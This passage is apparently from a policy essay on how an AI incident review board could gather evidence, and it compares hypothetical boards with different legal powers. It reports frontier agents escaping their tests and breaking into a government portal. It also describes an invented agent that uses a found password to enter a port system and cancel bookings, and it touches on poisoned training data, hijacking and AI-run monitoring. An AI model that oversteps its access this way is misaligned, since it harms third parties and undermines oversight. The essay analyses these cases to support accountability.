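| The collection of documents the system searches | Survives, but changes as people add and remove documents |
| Saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory | Survive if the software recorded them |
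| The model's weights | Stable, but usually only the developer has them |
| Training data and the history of how the developer built the model | Most stable, and often the hardest for outsiders to reach |

The items in the last two rows are often the best evidence of why a system misbehaved, and the people it harmed are the least likely to have them. A subpoena could help a board get those items, but it could not help with the top rows unless a rule already made companies keep the records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but a board might also investigate systems outside that category.

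Some good safety practices could also destroy evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to run agents on single-use machines where possible, and to build ways to shut agents down quickly. Both would limit the damage an agent can do. But when a company wipes a machine or terminates an agent, it may lose everything listed in the first four rows unless it has already copied the records elsewhere.

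### Running the model again

Engineers can test a broken valve on a bench, but an AI system may behave differently when it receives the same request twice, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The result can also depend on the documents the system found, the state of its tools and which of several models the provider sent the request to. A provider may also update a model without telling anyone, so investigators could test a version that didn't cause the harm.

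Being able to rerun a model gives AI investigators a big advantage over crash investigators, who cannot repeat a flight to see how often the crew misses a warning. A developer that has kept the right version of a model can run it a thousand times in a copy of the original setting and count how often it misbehaves. METR could not do this in July because it did not have access to the research model.

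Investigators also need to know that they have the right version of the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation," a verifiable, timestamped record that links a behavior to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. They think the field still lacks this capability. Without it, an outside investigator usually has to take the company's word for which model was running.

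*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them commercially. But the paper finds that those fifteen are ready only when the company running the model cooperates, since an uncooperative company could lie about which model it had deployed.

### What investigators can prove with different levels of access

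Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by the investigator's level of access. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the records of how the developer built it. Grey-box access covers the logs, instructions, documents and records of an agent's actions, but not the model's internals. Black-box access covers only the system's inputs and outputs.

They illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial firm uses an AI assistant that runs on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorized transaction.

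| Access | Investigator | What the investigator can show | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | The model's developer | Somebody had planted bad examples in the data for the model's later training, and these are linked to the behavior | High |
| Partial | The financial firm | A suspect document in its files does not reproduce the behavior by itself, and its policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
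| Outside only | A regulator | The harmful behavior was systematic, but its cause could be in the model or in what people fed it | Low |

The regulator also learns that the developer has already updated the model.

Even the developer's conclusion is less certain than the table suggests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behavior to particular training examples are often approximate in large models and hard for anyone else to reproduce. Ortega noted in 2025 that no tool could reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer, and wanted investigators to see some of a model's internals mainly to speed up tests from the outside. Nobody has yet evaluated the proposed division into access levels across a large set of real investigations.

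It fits the July breach fairly well, though. Hugging Face had roughly outside-only access to the agents. METR had partial access, which let it determine what the agents were trying to do but not how training had produced the behavior.

Investigators should not assume that an attacker or a defect caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the possibility that a model did something harmful while working exactly as its developer built it. Air accidents can also happen when every part works but the procedure is bad. Such cases may be harder to recognize in AI, because developers cannot fully specify how a model should behave.

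The access levels strengthen the case for legal powers. Without a subpoena or the developer's consent, an AI board would usually be limited to outside-only access unless a victim or customer shared its own records. The NTSB would be better off in the same position because it would still have the wreckage.

### What the October practices ask companies to keep

The ten practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA would make a board's job much easier if developers followed them. They range from preparing for an incident to informing the public about it. One is to collect, retain and analyze evidence. According to Hoefer, this involves keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did and writing an after-action report.

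The agencies also want developers to hold drills, write criteria for rating an incident's severity, and give outside victims a way to report incidents. They define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a developer recorded near misses, a board could compare an incident with them.

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the agencies' recommendations the government's most detailed advice on securing the environments where companies test models. It also reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. A company that did not notice an escape would have had no reason to save the records.

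The practices leave some gaps. The agencies list incident severity scores as an area for future work, so two developers could grade the same event differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 people about incidents involving "super intelligence," the administration's term for AI. NIST's list of future work includes evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users. When a customer runs an agent on another company's model, each company may assume the other is keeping the logs.

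Congress should also be careful about copying the agencies' definition of a control incident into a board's statute. The definition covers only actions that nobody told the agent to take. If an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the hijacking is not primarily a control incident. That is a sensible way to sort incidents once the cause is known, but a board has to open its investigation before then, and a developer could refuse to cooperate by claiming that an outsider had hijacked its agent. Transocean made a similar argument when it denied that its rig was a stationary source.

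### A few companies and not many outsiders

Because only a handful of companies train frontier models, a board could get to know each company's systems and agree in advance on how it would collect evidence. INPO had the same advantage with the nuclear utilities.

Losing one company's cooperation would harm an AI board more than it would harm the NTSB. The NTSB can learn about a type of aircraft from many airlines, while an AI board that lost the cooperation of one developer might lose access to information about a large part of the industry. Anonymous reporting would also be harder. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report, but a report about a frontier model that escaped from its developer's tests could have come from only a few companies.

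An AI incident review board would also lack the statistics that aviation has. Aviation regulators know roughly how many flights take off, so they can tell whether flying is becoming more dangerous or people are flying more. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that data on how much people use an AI system is missing or private for most types of harm. A rising number of reports could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention.

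Some AI failures are spread across many cases, with no single crash to investigate. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries summarized many cases, so the twelve represented roughly 10,000 to 110,000 cases. An AI board with an NTSB-style mandate might investigate one dramatic death and miss the wider pattern.

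Independent experts are scarce too. According to CyberScoop, critics told Congress and reporters that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few little-known groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and asked why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. OpenAI did bring in CrowdStrike after the July breach. But tracing a break-in takes different skills from working out why a model attempted it, and a board would probably need people with each.

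More staff would not be enough. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The October practices warn against relying on AI alone for monitoring. A board that used its own AI tools would have the same problem, as METR did in July.

### When the incident is not over

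A plane crash is over by the time investigators arrive, but in an AI incident the agents may still be running, the same model may be serving millions of other customers, and nobody can take back stolen weights.

Greene's advice to wait until an attack is over would be risky for an AI board, because the evidence disappears quickly. The board could tell the company on the first day to save its records, then hold interviews once the attack has ended. Saving records takes some effort from the people handling the emergency, but much less than answering questions.

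Ortega would go further and have a government agency coordinate emergency containment when appropriate. A regulator could do this, but a review board probably should not, since it would later have to judge whether the containment worked.

Many incidents come to light late, which is a bigger problem. If Anthropic had deleted its logs every 30 days, the logs of its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police would have been gone by the time it noticed the tip, and a duty to preserve evidence after an incident would not have saved them.

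However, a board that publishes the likely cause of an incident within weeks, even with some uncertainty, could prevent more harm in AI than early findings usually do in aviation. A developer can change a model or its safeguards for all its customers at once, whereas airlines may need years to install new equipment.

### Secret models and foreign evidence

A laboratory can examine a broken engine part without putting anyone at risk, but copying a frontier model to a government computer would create another place from which it could be stolen. Whoever stole it could run it without the developer's safeguards.

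It is safer for investigators to test the model on the developer's own premises, but then the developer controls the test. A digital fingerprint would help. This is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend fingerprinting weights and datasets. If a developer had to file the fingerprint with the board on the first day, the board could confirm months later that it was testing the same file. It would still need other records to show that this version was running during the incident.

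A board could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers without asking permission. But the person whose agent caused the harm might have modified the model, run it at home and kept no logs.

AI incidents that cross borders are harder to investigate. A company may train a model in one country, run it in another and sell it to a customer in a third. Aviation has a treaty for such cases, under which the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the plane was registered, operated, designed or built can take part. AI has no equivalent treaty. After OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, for example, a company in California had much of the evidence.

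A US board would have an advantage here because many leading developers are American, but investigators elsewhere would depend on its willingness to share information. Ansari suggests that countries could jointly set up authorities to certify the tools that verify how companies use AI, which no country could do alone. Even with these authorities, none of the twenty mechanisms in the review was adequate against a powerful state that ran the model itself.

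### One invented incident, three boards

The following incident is invented, though parts of it resemble real events. A US freight company uses an AI agent, which runs on a frontier developer's model, to book space for shipments of medicine. One night no space is left at a port in the Netherlands. The agent finds a port employee's password in an old email, logs in to the port's booking system and cancels other customers' bookings. Hospitals in two countries get their deliveries late.

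Three boards each try to investigate. One is voluntary and has industry members. Another has independent members but no subpoena power. The last has independent members, subpoena power and a law that requires companies to preserve evidence. The outcome depends on these assumptions:

- The freight company and the port cooperate with every board. The freight company hands over its log of the agent's actions on day 1, and the port sends its own records by day 30.
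- The freight company's log does not include the full text the model was working from. Only the developer has that, and it deletes it after 30 days. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, gives 30 days as OpenAI's published default for customers who connect their own software to its models.
- The developer replaces the model on day 20 but keeps the old version.
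- A month before the incident, an agent in one of the developer's internal tests also used a password it had found. The developer deletes test records after 120 days, so these will be gone on day 90.
- The developer will share records of the incident under a confidentiality agreement, but nothing about its internal tests unless a court orders it to.
- The voluntary board signed such an agreement before the incident. The independent board without subpoenas has to negotiate one, which takes until day 40.
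- The board with subpoenas tells the developer to stop deleting records on day 1, and the developer obeys. It challenges the subpoena for its test records and loses on day 150. This is optimistic, given how long Transocean held out.

| | Voluntary, with industry members | Independent, no subpoena | Independent, with subpoena and preservation duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | Freight company's log | Freight company's log | Freight company's log; developer must stop deleting records |
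| Day 30 | Adds the port's records and the text the model was working from | Adds the port's records | Adds the port's records and the text the model was working from |
| Day 180 | Adds the results of running the old model again | Adds the results of running the old model on a guess at the original text | Adds the results of running the old model again, the internal test records and staff testimony |

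The evidence determines when each board can answer the main questions:

| Question | Voluntary, with industry members | Independent, no subpoena | Independent, with subpoena and preservation duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agent do? | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| What instructions and documents was it working from? | Day 30 | Never | Day 30 |
| How often does the same model do this in the same situation? | By day 180 | Only roughly | By day 180 |
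| Had the developer seen this behavior before? | Never | Never | By day 180 |

The voluntary board learns more than the independent board without subpoena power, but mostly because it signed its agreement in advance, which an independent board could also do. Its industry members might help by guessing that the developer had run relevant tests and asking about them, but the developer would decline to answer and the board could only publish the refusal.

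The independent board without subpoena power could report that the developer deleted the most important text while lawyers were still negotiating. Readers would have little reason to suspect the board of protecting the company. A preservation duty alone would have saved the text, and the board would have received it on day 40.

The board with subpoenas relies even more on the duty to keep records. Without that duty, the developer would have deleted its test records on day 90, two months before the judge ordered it to hand them over. A slower court would only delay the answer, as long as the records survived.

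None of the boards could say with much confidence what in the model's training led it to use the password. The board with subpoena power could also demand the training data, but the methods for analyzing that data are still too approximate to settle the question.

Even the strongest board could do worse under different assumptions. If the port had refused to help, a US subpoena would not have reached it in the Netherlands. The freight company might also have had a contract under which the developer kept no customer data, which Darinor notes OpenAI offers. The text the model was working from would then have been gone before any board heard of the incident, unless the freight company had saved it. The company could have done so, because everything sent to the model passes through the software that runs its agent.
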